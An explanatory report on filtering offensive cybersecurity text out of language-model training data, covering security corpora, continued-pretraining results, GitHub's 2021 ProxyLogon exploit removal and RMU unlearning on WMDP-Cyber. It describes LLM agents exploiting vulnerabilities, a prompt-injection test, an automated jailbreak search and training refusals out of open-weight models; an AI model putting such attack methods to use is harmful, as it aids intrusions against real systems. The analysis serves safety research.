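Cisco's 0.6% is the share of a raw crawl that remained after processing, which included removing web-page formatting, so it doesn't estimate the share of security text on the web. The other two figures do, and they differ by a factor of five. Part of the gap probably comes from the training examples, since Reddit and Stack Exchange discussions cover far more everyday computing problems than a threat analyst's files do. RedSage's final 11.7 billion tokens include some general educational text, which the team mixed in so that the model wouldn't forget other subjects. The team stopped at that size to save computing time.

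Security text is also very repetitive. Yu and colleagues cut 20.3 million documents to 3.4 million by removing near-duplicates. In a separate test on the highest-scoring text, a model trained on the deduplicated version clearly outperformed one trained on an equally large sample that still contained duplicates.

Cisco's team tested several common quality-filtering rules on 1,000 documents and dropped most of them because they deleted pages from the CVE and ATT&CK catalogues. Trend Micro's team left out a standard rule that deletes any document containing a curly bracket, which would have removed a good deal of code. A developer who applies such rules unchanged may already be removing defensive security text by accident.

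### The arithmetic of a filter

Suppose security text makes up a share *s* of a corpus. A filter removes a share *r* of that text (its recall) and wrongly removes a share *f* of everything else (its false-positive rate). For every security token it removes, the developer loses this many harmless tokens:

f(1 − s) / (rs)

Filtering removes a fraction *rs* + *f*(1 − *s*) of the corpus, which is close to *f* when *s* is much smaller than *f*. The table gives this fraction for a recall of 90%.

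| Share of security text (s) | False-positive rate (f) | Harmless tokens lost per security token removed | Share of the whole corpus removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.55% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 11 | 5.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1 | 0.19% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 11 | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 56 | 5.1% |

Even a good filter looks wasteful when the subject it targets is rare. If security text is 0.1% of the corpus and the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless tokens, it deletes eleven harmless tokens for each security token it removes, but the corpus loses only about 1% of its tokens.

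RedSage doesn't give a false-positive rate, but its other figures imply about 1.2% on the validation articles. The rate on FineWeb must be lower, because the classifier flagged only 0.51% of the documents there, correctly or not. If precision were the same on FineWeb as on the validation set, a filter using this classifier would remove about one harmless token for every fifteen security tokens. Precision is probably lower on FineWeb, because security articles made up roughly a sixth of the validation set and are far rarer on the web. If half of the flagged text were harmless, the filter would remove one harmless token for every security token, and if nine-tenths were, it would remove nine. In all three cases, it would remove 0.52% of the corpus.

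Losing that much text hardly matters, since O'Brien and colleagues removed far more with little harm to their models. The harm depends on which text is removed, because the mistakes fall mostly on neighbouring subjects, as they did in Anthropic's experiment. All three classifiers also had the easier job of telling security text from everything else. Removing only offensive material would require separating it from defensive material, which none of these teams tried. Suppose that security text is 0.5% of a corpus and that a fifth of it is offensive, slightly below the proportion in RedSage's core. A filter with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of just 0.1% would remove 0.19% of the corpus. But if all the false positives were defensive security text, the filter would delete a quarter of that text.

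Recall matters too, because it determines how much security text the filter misses. If RedSage's classifier performed as well on FineWeb as it did in validation, it would miss about 9 billion tokens of security text there, more than half the amount Trend Micro collected from FineWeb before removing duplicates.

### What the models learned

The three document-based projects each took a general model with eight billion parameters and continued its pretraining on the new text. The table gives each team's own scores from before and after this training. In the first test, the model reads a CVE description and names the underlying type of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of more than 900 categories. CyberMetric has 500 multiple-choice security questions that human experts checked. MMLU covers school and university subjects, and MT-Bench rates a model's answers in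 conversation from 1 to 10.

| Model and its base | Naming the type of flaw | CyberMetric | General test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primus (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 59.1% → 67.8% | 85.6% → 86.6% | MT-Bench: 8.35 → 7.91 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B (Llama 3.1 8B) | 63.0% → 72.0% | 84.8% → 84.8% | MMLU: 61.7% → 59.3% |
| RedSage (Qwen3 8B) | 63.5% → 78.4% | 92.0% → 92.6% | MMLU: 78.7% → 77.8% |

All three models became much better at naming flaws but hardly changed on CyberMetric. On SecBench, another set of security questions, Foundation-Sec-8B and RedSage each scored about a point lower than its base model. The extra text seems to have taught them the contents of security catalogues more than a general understanding of security.

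Some of the advertised gains are less impressive than they sound. Trend Micro reports an improvement of 15.88%, but this is the change in a sum of seven scores, and about half of it comes from one task, predicting the official severity rating of a vulnerability. The 5.05-point gain on general tests in RedSage's abstract is the model's lead over the instruction-tuned version of Cisco's model. Before the RedSage team added instruction data, mostly unrelated to security, its model scored 1.6 points lower on general tests than the Qwen model it started from.

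The MT-Bench loss in Primus appeared after Trend Micro fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. The team recovered most of it by blending the new model's weights with the original Llama's at a ratio of three to one, which raised the score to 8.29 and kept nearly all of the security gains.

Larger corpora didn't always improve models more. RedSage's curated core of 150 million tokens raised its average on outside security tests by 3.6 points, while 11.7 billion tokens of filtered web text raised it by 1.9. The core probably helped more because it contained the CWE list itself. In Trend Micro's Primus experiment, web text helped far more than the curated set, which was mostly vulnerability records and company web pages. Training on that set alone made the model slightly worse at predicting severity.

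None of these tests requires a model to attack anything, and Cisco's team notes that it didn't design its model for coding. Alias Robotics did test a model's ability to attack. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) introduces a design of the same name, short for Cybersecurity Transformer, and a first model, alias3-micro, with about four billion parameters. The company trained the model on its private collection of records of AI agents working through security tasks, plus new attempts at 55 CTF tasks.

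The training method was distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. The small model writes its own next step in a security task, the larger model assigns probabilities to the same words, and training reduces this quantity:

Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log( pₜ(v) / qₜ(v) )

Here pₜ(v) is the probability the small model gives to word *v* at position *t*, and qₜ(v) is the probability the larger model gives to it. The sum is large when the small model gives high probability to words that the larger model gives low probability, so the small model learns to act as the larger one would in situations the small model has reached by itself.

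The attack test uses Cybench, a public set of 40 CTF challenges split into 171 subtasks. A model gets one attempt and at most five steps per subtask, and the test reveals the right answer before the next one. Alias3-micro solved 36 subtasks (21.1%), compared with 7.6% for the base model, Qwen3.5-4B. Alias Robotics excluded Cybench material from the training data. It estimates that renting the computing for the whole training effort would cost between \$220 and \$630.

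This is a large gain in something close to offensive skill, but the model learned from worked attempts and a more capable teacher, so the result is weak evidence about documents such as writeups. It is more relevant to the RL environments and practice tasks that a developer might drop. Mistral Large 4, a larger general model, also did well without this training, solving 54.4% under the same rules. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved only 29.2%, in a run that covered 38 of the 40 challenges, which suggests that the score depends partly on how a model copes with the five-step limit and strict answer format. An audit of another model's low score found that it had often run out of steps or triggered the automatic marker too early.

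Alias Robotics didn't report a general test such as MMLU, but it compared the two models on defensive work. When writing out its answers, alias3-micro was better than its base at reviewing Java code for flaws (88.8% against 71.0%) but worse at spotting phishing emails (60.1% against 72.0%) and at extracting facts from vulnerability findings (38.0% against 47.0%). A separate component for quick decisions scored 92.5% on phishing. The specialised model also seemed easier to trick with instructions hidden in the material it was reading. It made the tool call the attacker wanted in 14 of 89 cases, compared with 7 for the base, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

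### Does removing the data do the reverse?

These results don't show that removing security text hurts a model, even if adding it helps. Adding it made all three models slightly worse on general tests, but nobody would expect removing it to improve their general scores. Those losses came from training for a long time on one subject, which filtering doesn't involve.

The security gains have a similar problem, because the base models had already seen much of this material in web text. Qwen3 8B had trained on 36 trillion tokens, about twice the size of FineWeb, and answered 84.2% of RedSage's own security questions before anyone gave it extra text. The experiments therefore measure the effect of further exposure to security text. The first exposure may help far more, in which case these gains understate how much a filter would weaken a model's security skills. They may also overstate it, because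 the teams concentrated the text at the end of training, while normal pretraining scatters it among trillions of other tokens.

Trend Micro, Cisco and the RedSage team all started from models that had already been trained, so none of them could compare a model that had seen the security text with one that never had.

The gains are also mostly in knowledge, not in the ability to carry out an attack. The clearest gain, in naming the type of flaw behind a CVE entry, helps defenders sort and prioritise vulnerabilities. If removing the security material did reverse that gain, the filter would take away a defensive skill, and these three projects provide no evidence that attackers would lose anything comparable.

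Finally, the developers mostly tested their own models. The RedSage team wrote its 30,000 multiple-choice questions from the same curated documents it used for training. It removed training conversations that were too similar to the questions but kept the source documents in the training data. Even with this advantage, continued pretraining raised the score by less than a point. Alias Robotics says others have confirmed its Cybench result but doesn't name them.

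The RedSage team also re-tested competing models, a useful check even though the team had a reason to hope for low scores. Foundation-Sec-8B beat its base model by an average of 1.5 points across the security tests and lost 2.7 points on MMLU, close to what Kassianik and colleagues had reported. The first Primus model gained an average of 3.2 points, but that average combines a 26-point rise on one test with an 18-point fall on another. Changes that large probably reflect how a model handles question formats more than what it knows about security. On RedSage's own questions, the same Primus model did no better than the Llama model it was built from.

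## GitHub's removal of a ProxyLogon exploit in 2021

The security corpora hold very little runnable attack code. Much of it is on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code. In March 2021 GitHub deleted an exploit for flaws that attackers were then using to break into email servers around the world. GitHub was trying to keep the exploit from attackers without doing much harm to defenders, which is also the aim of a cyber filter. The public record shows fairly well what attackers could still get afterwards.

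### Patches, attacks and a proof of concept

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft (2021) released emergency patches for four vulnerabilities in Exchange, its email server software, and announced that a group it called Hafnium was already using them. Microsoft judged the group to be state-sponsored and based in China. Researchers named the attack ProxyLogon. One of the flaws, CVE-2021-26855, let an outsider send requests that the server accepted as its own, so the attacker needed no password. Another, CVE-2021-27065, let an attacker who had bypassed the login write a file anywhere on the server. Attackers used it to leave a web shell, a small page through which they could run commands later, even after the owner had installed the patch.

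Attackers were exploiting the flaws well before Microsoft released a patch. *Exchange servers under siege* (2021), by the Slovak security company ESET, dates the first known attack to 3 January, two days before a researcher reported the flaws to Microsoft. From 28 February, ESET saw several more groups break into servers, one of them only hours before the patch came out. None of these groups can have worked out the exploit from the patch. The day after the release, many others began scanning for vulnerable servers and breaking into them in large numbers. By 10 March, ESET had identified more than ten groups and found web shells on over 5,000 servers in more than 115 countries, though it could only see servers that ran its own products.

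On that day the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted a PoC on GitHub that combined the two flaws. The Record's *PoC released for Microsoft Exchange ProxyLogon vulnerabilities* called it the first functional public PoC, since earlier postings had mostly been jokes or hadn't worked. Three researchers who examined it said it could run malicious code on a server, though two said it needed some adjustment first. Jang had broken the code deliberately and told a reporter that it would crash with many errors, "just for trolling the reader", according to Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021).

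GitHub took the code down within hours. Its spokesperson acknowledged that publishing proof-of-concept exploits has educational and research value, but said this one broke the site's rules because it concerned a recently disclosed vulnerability that attackers were exploiting. Jang told Franceschi-Bicchierai, in *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github*, that he had wanted to give people a last chance to patch their servers, and that "it's ok to take down the Proof of Concept".

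### The quarrel among researchers

Other researchers objected more strongly than he did. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* (2021), a copy of an Ars Technica article, quotes Dave Kennedy, founder of the security firm TrustedSec, who was appalled that Microsoft's own site had deleted a researcher's exploit code for a Microsoft product that already had a patch. Some critics said GitHub had left up similar code for attacking other companies' products, and some promised to move their work elsewhere. More generally, Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, saw no way to share tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, and thought the benefits outweighed the risks. He gave the example of Metasploit, which both groups use.

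Marcus Hutchins, one of the three people to confirm that Jang's code worked, defended the removal. He said he had seen GitHub delete malicious code aimed at other companies' products too, and he doubted that Microsoft had played any part. He replied to Kennedy that more than 50,000 servers were still unpatched and that publishing a nearly complete attack in that situation was reckless. One scan that week found 46,000 unpatched servers, while the security firm Palo Alto Networks estimated 125,000.

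The two sides disagreed partly about when a vulnerability counts as fixed. Project Zero often publishes its PoCs almost immediately after a patch becomes available. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, argued in CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* that this gives owners a reason to install the patch. Other analysts answered that small organisations often can't patch quickly even when they have a reason to. Small and medium-sized businesses ran most Exchange servers of the affected type.

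They also disagreed about whether defenders need the code itself. Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary thought researchers should study an exploit privately and then publish defensive measures based on it. His approach, like the runnable-code filter imagined for Log4Shell, works if someone trustworthy has already studied the exploit. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, complained in an opinion piece, *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*, that the removal stopped defenders from analysing the code while attackers shared it on underground forums.

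### The policy GitHub wrote afterwards

On 29 April, GitHub opened a public consultation on its rules for attack code. In *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021), Mike Hanley, GitHub's chief security officer, proposed that GitHub forbid "actively harmful content" but welcome "at-rest code in support of security research". The consultation closed on 1 June, and GitHub published the final version on 4 June. In *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), Hanley conceded that the old wording had been so broad that people could read it as hostile to dual-use projects.

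The new rules explicitly allow dual-use security tools and research on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits, and GitHub says it assumes good intentions. The rules forbid using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as delivering malicious programs from it or controlling hijacked machines through it. GitHub defines technical harm as overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss.

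GitHub can still restrict dual-use code in rare cases, if abuse is very widespread and attackers are fetching the code from GitHub during a campaign. Under the version of its policy in force in July 2026, GitHub says it would usually require visitors to log in to see the content. It would delete the content only as a last resort, for example when somebody has posted it as a gist (GitHub's format for sharing short files), as Jang did. Restrictions are temporary where feasible, owners can appeal, and GitHub says it doesn't intend to permanently purge the content or copies of it from the site.

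Jang's code might well survive under these rules. GitHub said it removed the code in March because attackers were exploiting the vulnerability. It would now also have to show that they were using the copy on GitHub. After seeing a draft of the rules, Tenable still wanted GitHub to drop every clause that let it restrict dual-use content, arguing that those clauses would apply during widespread attacks, when defenders most need the code.

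Under the policy, GitHub now judges an exploit by how people use it rather than by its content. Developers who filter training data can't do this, because they decide whether to keep a text long before anyone uses the model. GitHub can put a file behind a login for two weeks and then release it, but a developer who has filtered out the file has to train the model again to include it. Some of these restrictions might also keep files out of training data by accident, because a crawler that can't log in can't collect them.

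GitHub also recommends, but does not require, that authors mark potentially harmful research with a disclaimer in the project's description or in the code. A filter that used these disclaimers as labels would tend to remove responsible research and keep code by less careful people, because careful authors are the most likely to add them. The location of the code is a better clue in at least one case. GitHub runs npm, a registry from which programs install JavaScript packages automatically, and it considers npm a place for running code and not for research, so an exploit that is acceptable in a repository may not be acceptable as an npm package.

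Researchers have continued to publish Exchange exploits on GitHub. In 2022 a researcher posting as Janggggg, possibly the same person, uploaded a proof-of-concept exploit for a later pair of Exchange flaws known as ProxyNotShell, according to Messageware, a company that sells security products for Exchange.

### What attackers lost

Jang's code stayed online on GitLab, a GitHub competitor, and on archive sites, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021). A second proof-of-concept exploit followed within days. On 13 March the analyst Will Dormann confirmed that it had put a web shell on his test server, in a message reproduced by Threatpost (2021). ReliaQuest's *Microsoft Exchange Server Exploit* (2021), a security company's account of the following weeks, reports that this second version needed only minor changes and that the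 person who tested it thought people without much technical skill could use it.

An attacker with some skill could also build the exploit. The security firm Praetorian compared the Exchange files from before and after the patch and used the changes to identify the flaws. It published its method shortly before Jang's post but left out the finished code. Several researchers still objected because they expected the explanation to speed up the development of a working exploit.

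Attackers also had routes that needed no public document. Microsoft had sent PoC code to about 80 security partners on 23 February, and some tools in the second wave of attacks resembled it. According to Help Net Security's *As attacks on Exchange servers escalate, Microsoft investigates potential PoC exploit leak*, the company therefore investigated whether a partner had leaked the code. Some intruders may have taken over web shells that others had left behind, which takes much less skill than breaking in. ReliaQuest found a seller on a Chinese-language market offering up to a thousand copies of an Exchange exploit at \$8,000 each. None appeared to have sold when ReliaQuest captured the listing, and the offer may have been a fraud, but it gives a rough idea of what a criminal might have had to pay for the kind of code Jang published for free.

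GitHub's removal of the code did not affect the groups that had been attacking since January or February. Criminals who could write or repair an exploit lost a few minutes of searching. The removal mainly affected people who depended on finding a finished tool. Such people existed, since within days of Microsoft's announcement forum users were asking whether a PoC was public. They had to find the GitLab copy or wait for the second version, which appeared about three days later.

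Three days made some difference. Microsoft's *Protecting on-premises Exchange Servers against recent attacks* (2021) counts vulnerable servers using data from the security company RiskIQ, and its *Analyzing attacks taking advantage of the Exchange Server vulnerabilities* (2021) reports that more than 92% of known servers had the patch or a temporary fix by 25 March. The daily rates below come from simple division.

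| Period | Vulnerable servers | Fall per day | What was public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 9 March | At most 400,000, falling to just over 100,000 | Up to about 40,000 | Patches and warnings, but no working exploit |
| 9 to 12 March | Just over 100,000, falling to about 82,000 | About 6,000 | Jang's PoC from 10 March |
| 12 to 25 March | About 82,000, falling to about 30,000 | About 4,000 | A second PoC, and a one-click fix from Microsoft on 15 March |

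An attacker who got the exploit on 13 March instead of 10 March had roughly a fifth fewer targets. The same figures count against Moussouris's argument, at least in this case, because most owners had patched before there was a working public exploit to prompt them, and patching didn't speed up after Jang's post. However, those who patched late may have been the hardest to reach, and they might have patched even more slowly without the PoC.

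### Do public exploits speed up attacks?

Attacks rose after the code came out. In *Exploits on Organizations Worldwide Grow Tenfold after Microsoft's Revelation of Four Zero-days*, Balmas, Finkelsteen and colleagues (2021) counted 700 attempts on 11 March and over 7,200 on 15 March against organisations monitored by their company, Check Point. But the count starts the day after Jang's post, so it has no baseline from before the code was public, and mass exploitation had begun a week earlier. Microsoft says that attackers added the exploit to their tools "whether through modifying public proof of concept exploits or their own research", but does not estimate how many did each. The operators of Pydomer, a family of ransomware (programs that encrypt a victim's files and demand payment), seem the most likely to have benefited. They broke into many of their roughly 1,500 servers between 18 and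 20 March, later than some other attackers and after both proofs of concept were published, but nobody has shown which exploit they used.

Evidence from many vulnerabilities is more useful than the ProxyLogon episode alone. *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) matched about 76,000 vulnerabilities published between 2009 and 2018 with collections of public exploit code and with reports of attacks from security companies' sensors. Attackers had used about 5.5% of the vulnerabilities. Public exploit code existed for about one in eight of all the vulnerabilities and about half of the attacked ones. A vulnerability with public code was therefore roughly seven times as likely to have been attacked as one without.

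This doesn't show that publishing code makes an attack seven times as likely, because researchers and attackers both choose widely used programs with serious flaws. Some public code also comes after the attacks, as it did with ProxyLogon, and was written because of them. The data is also biased toward public exploits, because the sensors only detect attacks they have a rule for, and rules are easier to write when the exploit is public. Attackers managed without public code in about half of the cases, so keeping code off the web could not have prevented those attacks. The study can't show how many of the rest would have gone ahead anyway, and it didn't measure how much faster defenders patched or wrote detection rules because of the code. Ormandy and Moussouris had that benefit in mind, and the ProxyLogon figures are a poor substitute for measuring it.

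### From a website to a model's memory

Filtering a document out of training data doesn't remove it from the web, and a user can still paste it into the prompt or let the model search for it. An attacker therefore has even more ways to get around a training filter than to get around GitHub's removal.

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters for hacking. They collected 15 one-day vulnerabilities, which are already public but which some owners haven't patched. They gave an agent, a language model that can run commands and use web pages, the CVE description of each. With GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, the agent exploited 87% of them. Without the descriptions, it exploited 7%, or one in 15.

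Eleven of the 15 vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent still exploited nine of those eleven. The model couldn't have learned about these flaws in training, just as if a perfect filter had removed them, but a short description was enough to make up for that. The agent could also search the web, and some security researchers objected at the time that exploits for most of these flaws were already public, so it might have found and used them without inventing anything. That makes the result less impressive as hacking but hardly weakens the point about filtering, since an attacker's agent could search in the same way.

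The experiment was small, and models have improved a great deal since. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), by the same group, showed that a planning agent that assigned work to specialised agents did more than four times as well as a single agent when neither had a description of the flaw, though still less well than an agent that had one. Removing old CVE entries from the training data would do little to stop a model that can find flaws for itself.

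One argument against filtering is that it gains little. The most dangerous vulnerabilities are new ones, and training data contains nothing about them to filter, as Log4Shell showed. Documents about old vulnerabilities remain online, and a model that never saw them in training can still use them when somebody supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues found this when they gave their filtered biology models the relevant abstract. On this argument, filtering changes where attackers get their information but leaves what they can do almost unchanged.

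The last step is the weakest because answering a question about a supplied abstract is mostly reading, while turning a supplied description into a working attack also takes skill. Fang and colleagues gave the same descriptions to GPT-3.5 and several open-weight models, and none exploited any of the vulnerabilities.

If the argument is right, filtering should also do less harm to defenders, which people who use the argument to oppose filtering don't always notice. Defenders could download Jang's code from GitLab as easily as anyone, although Tenable said that attackers kept sharing it while defenders lost it. Some asymmetry remains, since a bank may forbid its employees to fetch exploits from unfamiliar sites and may also forbid them to let a model search the web freely. In general, though, an administrator can paste an advisory into a prompt just as an attacker can paste a writeup.

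### What looking things up doesn't replace

Supporters of filtering can argue that delaying attackers helps even when the material is available elsewhere. The Exchange figures support this, since the number of vulnerable servers fell every day. But for a flaw the model's developer has never heard of, a filter could only slow attackers down by making the model worse at reading patches or repairing exploits. For old flaws, filtering delays attackers only by the few seconds a search takes.

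Scale is a more serious consideration. Once an attacker has a working exploit, using it on a thousand servers takes little more effort than using it on one, with or without a model. The steps after the break-in take more work. Microsoft found that many of the compromised Exchange servers had not yet suffered a second stage, such as data theft or human-operated ransomware. It suggested that the intruders were keeping access for later, and a shortage of skilled people may be part of the reason. A model that could explore a network, collect passwords and decide what to steal would remove that shortage. This work draws on the technique guides and writeups in the security corpora. If those had been left out of a model's training, an attacker who had to look up each step for each victim would need either a great many prompts or an agent that could search on its own. Such agents are now common,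 so the benefit of removing the guides depends on how much worse an agent performs when it has to read about a technique first.

Unskilled attackers stand to lose the most when a document is unavailable, as they did in March 2021, but they can now ask a language model to repair a broken exploit. Researchers often publish PoCs with parts missing or, as Jang did, with errors added, so that experts can learn from them but beginners can't use them. If the errors are ordinary programming mistakes, a cyber filter probably wouldn't stop a model from fixing them, because that takes general coding skill. If a missing part requires knowledge of how exploits work, the filter may help. A developer who hosts the model can also refuse such a request, but users can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, so the case for filtering is strongest for those models.

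An open-weight model running without an internet connection can still look up material that was filtered from its training data, because an attacker can save the documents locally and let the model search them, which is a routine setup. RedSage's curated collection of 150 million tokens would take up roughly 600 megabytes as plain text, far less than the weights of the eight-billion-parameter model that the team trained on it. Lack of a connection is a real obstacle only for somebody who doesn't know which documents to save, or whose machine is too small to hold more than the model.

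Filtering may remove skill as well as facts, which is the best reply to the objection that the material is still easy to find online. A CVE description identifies the flaw to attack, and Praetorian's post explains how to compare two versions of a program, but most people who read both still couldn't write a working exploit. People learn to do that through practice and many worked examples, and the same may be true of models. If models learn the skill from exploit code and writeups, filtering those out removes an ability that a search can't quickly restore, although an attacker might restore part of it by fine-tuning on the same public writeups. If they learn it from ordinary programming, filtering mainly removes facts that are easy to look up. Fang's experiment can't separate these possibilities because it compared models that differed in size, training and general ability, and it had no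 version of GPT-4 trained without exploits.

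## WMDP-Cyber: removing hacking knowledge after training

A developer can compare a model with and without hacking knowledge by training it once and then using unlearning, which changes the trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen body of knowledge. Unlearning takes a tiny fraction of the computing that pretraining does, and several teams have tried it on hacking. They usually measure the result with the cyber part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of test questions. O'Brien and colleagues used the biology part to design and test their filter.

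### What the questions cover

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,987 are about cybersecurity and the rest about biological and chemical weapons. A Center for AI Safety post about the first release, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives a total of 4,157. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed every time would score 25% on average, and its score on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions would nearly always be within two percentage points of that.

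The cyber questions follow the stages of an attack.

| Stage | Questions | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 271 | General security concepts |
| Reconnaissance | 20 | Gathering information about a target, for example from search engines |
| Weaponisation and vulnerability discovery | 1,242 | Reading code, files and network traffic, knowing common tools, and very simple exploit writing |
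| Exploitation | 272 | Using attack toolkits such as Metasploit |
| Post-exploitation | 182 | Keeping control of a machine without its owner noticing |

Li and colleagues concentrated on the weaponisation stage because it is often the hardest. Finding a flaw in a valuable target and writing an exploit for it can take years, but once somebody packages the exploit into a toolkit, much less skilled people can use it. About 880 of the questions deal with assembly code (the low-level instructions a processor runs), program functions or captured network packets.

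The team wanted questions close to dangerous knowledge that didn't reveal any of it. It aimed to exclude both basic facts, such as that ransomware is a type of malware, and methods of attacking power grids. The questions cover topics between these two levels, such as reverse engineering, which means working out how a program operates from its finished form. The team dropped any question that experts considered sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, but not the cyber questions, because most of the worries concerned the other two subjects. Lawyers also checked the set against US export controls.

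Some of the cyber questions are plainly harmless. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, had people rate a sample of 128 and judged that 20 of them did not test dangerous knowledge. One was "Which command is used to change the permissions of a file?" (On Linux the answer is chmod, which administrators use all the time.)

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) alongside the WMDP questions. For each token a language model reads, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations when it reads hacking text and normal ones when it reads anything else.

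The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, picks one layer, and draws a random direction **u**, a list of numbers with a total length of 1, which stays the same throughout. The model then reads passages from a "forget" set, and the developer computes

forget loss = average over tokens t of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

Here h(t) is the layer's activations on token t, and c is a constant that sets how far to push them. The expression between the bars is the difference between the activations and the target c·u, and the formula sums the squares of its entries. Reducing this loss moves the activations on hacking text towards c·u, regardless of the text's content.

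On its own, this would wreck the model, so the developer also has it read passages from a "retain" set and computes

retain loss = average over tokens t of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

where h₀(t) stands for the frozen copy's activations on the same token. Reducing this loss keeps the model's handling of ordinary text close to what it was. Training then minimises the sum

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

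with α between 350 and 1,600, depending on the model. The team trained only the chosen layer and the two before it, for at most 500 batches of text, and alternated between biology and cyber passages to unlearn both.

CUT, an earlier version of RMU, steered the model's activations in a direction meant to make them resemble a novice's. The team then found that the direction made no difference. CUT worked because it made the activations so large that the later layers could not process them. An RMU model asked about hacking therefore tends to produce gibberish rather than answer as a beginner would.

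### What the model had to forget and keep

Li and colleagues collected the cyber forget set from GitHub. They searched for about twenty phrases, including "binary exploitation", "firewall bypass", "data exfiltration" and "red team", and had the language model Mixtral rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive content. They kept passages that scored 9 or more. They told Mixtral to count text as offensive if it had enough procedure, detail or code for a reader to carry out an attack, and to reject textbooks and lists of resources that only discuss attacks.

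This is one of the few published attempts to separate offensive security text from other security text. But Mixtral rated whether passages were usable, not their purpose, so a penetration tester's guide would score as high as a criminal's. Two of the search phrases, "dynamic analysis" and "network sniffing", also describe routine work for malware analysts and network defenders.

The team gathered GitHub passages on data structures, databases, operating systems, web development and similar topics for the retain set, but used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. RMU worked better when the retain set had little in common with the forget set, because training on related text tended to restore the knowledge the method had just removed. With Wikitext as the retain set, no part of the training was aimed at preserving the model's knowledge of defensive security. The GitHub set would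 have helped only a little, since none of its search terms was about security.

### Scores before and after

The table gives results for three open-weight models that were strong for their size in early 2024. The general test is MMLU again, and two of its subjects are closely related to hacking.

| Model | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU computer security | MMLU college computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
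| Zephyr-7B | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 65% → 45% | 50% → 49% |
| Yi-34B | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 84% → 46% | 63% → 57% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 80% → 58% | 64% → 67% |

RMU lowered all three models' scores on the hacking questions to near chance and reduced their overall MMLU scores by one or two points. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr. SSD, which lowered the score on the hacking questions the most of the three, still left it at 35.0% and cut the MMLU score to 40.7%. RMU lowered the models' scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test, by between 0.06 and 0.23 points.

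The damage shows up in computer security, where all three models lost more points than on WMDP-Cyber itself. Yi-34B lost 38 points on computer security and 21 on WMDP-Cyber. The comparison is a little unfair because the models started further above chance on computer security. RMU removed about four-fifths of each model's lead over guessing on WMDP-Cyber, and between two-fifths and two-thirds on computer security. Even so, the MMLU questions are introductory and test the kind of knowledge the team had meant to preserve.

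The overall MMLU score shows almost none of this, because computer security is only one of its 57 subjects. A developer could truthfully report that unlearning lowered the model's general ability by one point, and a security team using the model would still find it much worse.

Computer science scores held up better, changing by −1, −6 and +3 points. Since the subject has only 100 questions, none of these changes is clearly more than chance. This suggests that RMU can separate hacking from academic computing. It doesn't show that the models could still program, because MMLU doesn't test writing code.

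The same thing happened in biology, where Zephyr's virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%. It also happened in subjects unrelated to weapons. When Li and colleagues used RMU to remove international and professional law from Zephyr, its score on jurisprudence, which they had wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics lowered its econometrics score by only about four points. RMU does the most damage to neighbouring subjects that share vocabulary and ideas with the target, as defensive security does with hacking.

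Li and colleagues acknowledged this. They suggested that future methods might remove knowledge more precisely by using the subject-specific retain sets. They also thought WMDP-Bio was more useful for unlearning than WMDP-Cyber, because some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, is mainly useful to attackers, while most security knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders. They didn't attempt unlearning for chemistry because they weren't sure the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. For defenders, they proposed structured access, in which vetted users get the original model and ordinary users get the unlearned one. Rathi and Radford suggest the same split for filtered models. Unlearning makes this easy because the developer already has both versions.

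### Getting the knowledge back

The team designed RMU for models that stay on the developer's servers. Attackers can try to trick such a model or fine-tune it through the developer's service, and the developer can apply unlearning again after the fine-tuning. RMU did well against these attackers, though the evidence is thin. The team trained simple classifiers to read the answers to WMDP questions from the unlearned models' activations, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. The team also ran an automated search for a jailbreak, a string of characters that gets a model to answer a question it would otherwise refuse. The search succeeded in under 50 steps on the original Yi-34B. On the unlearned version, it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours, but the team tried only one cyber question and one biology question.

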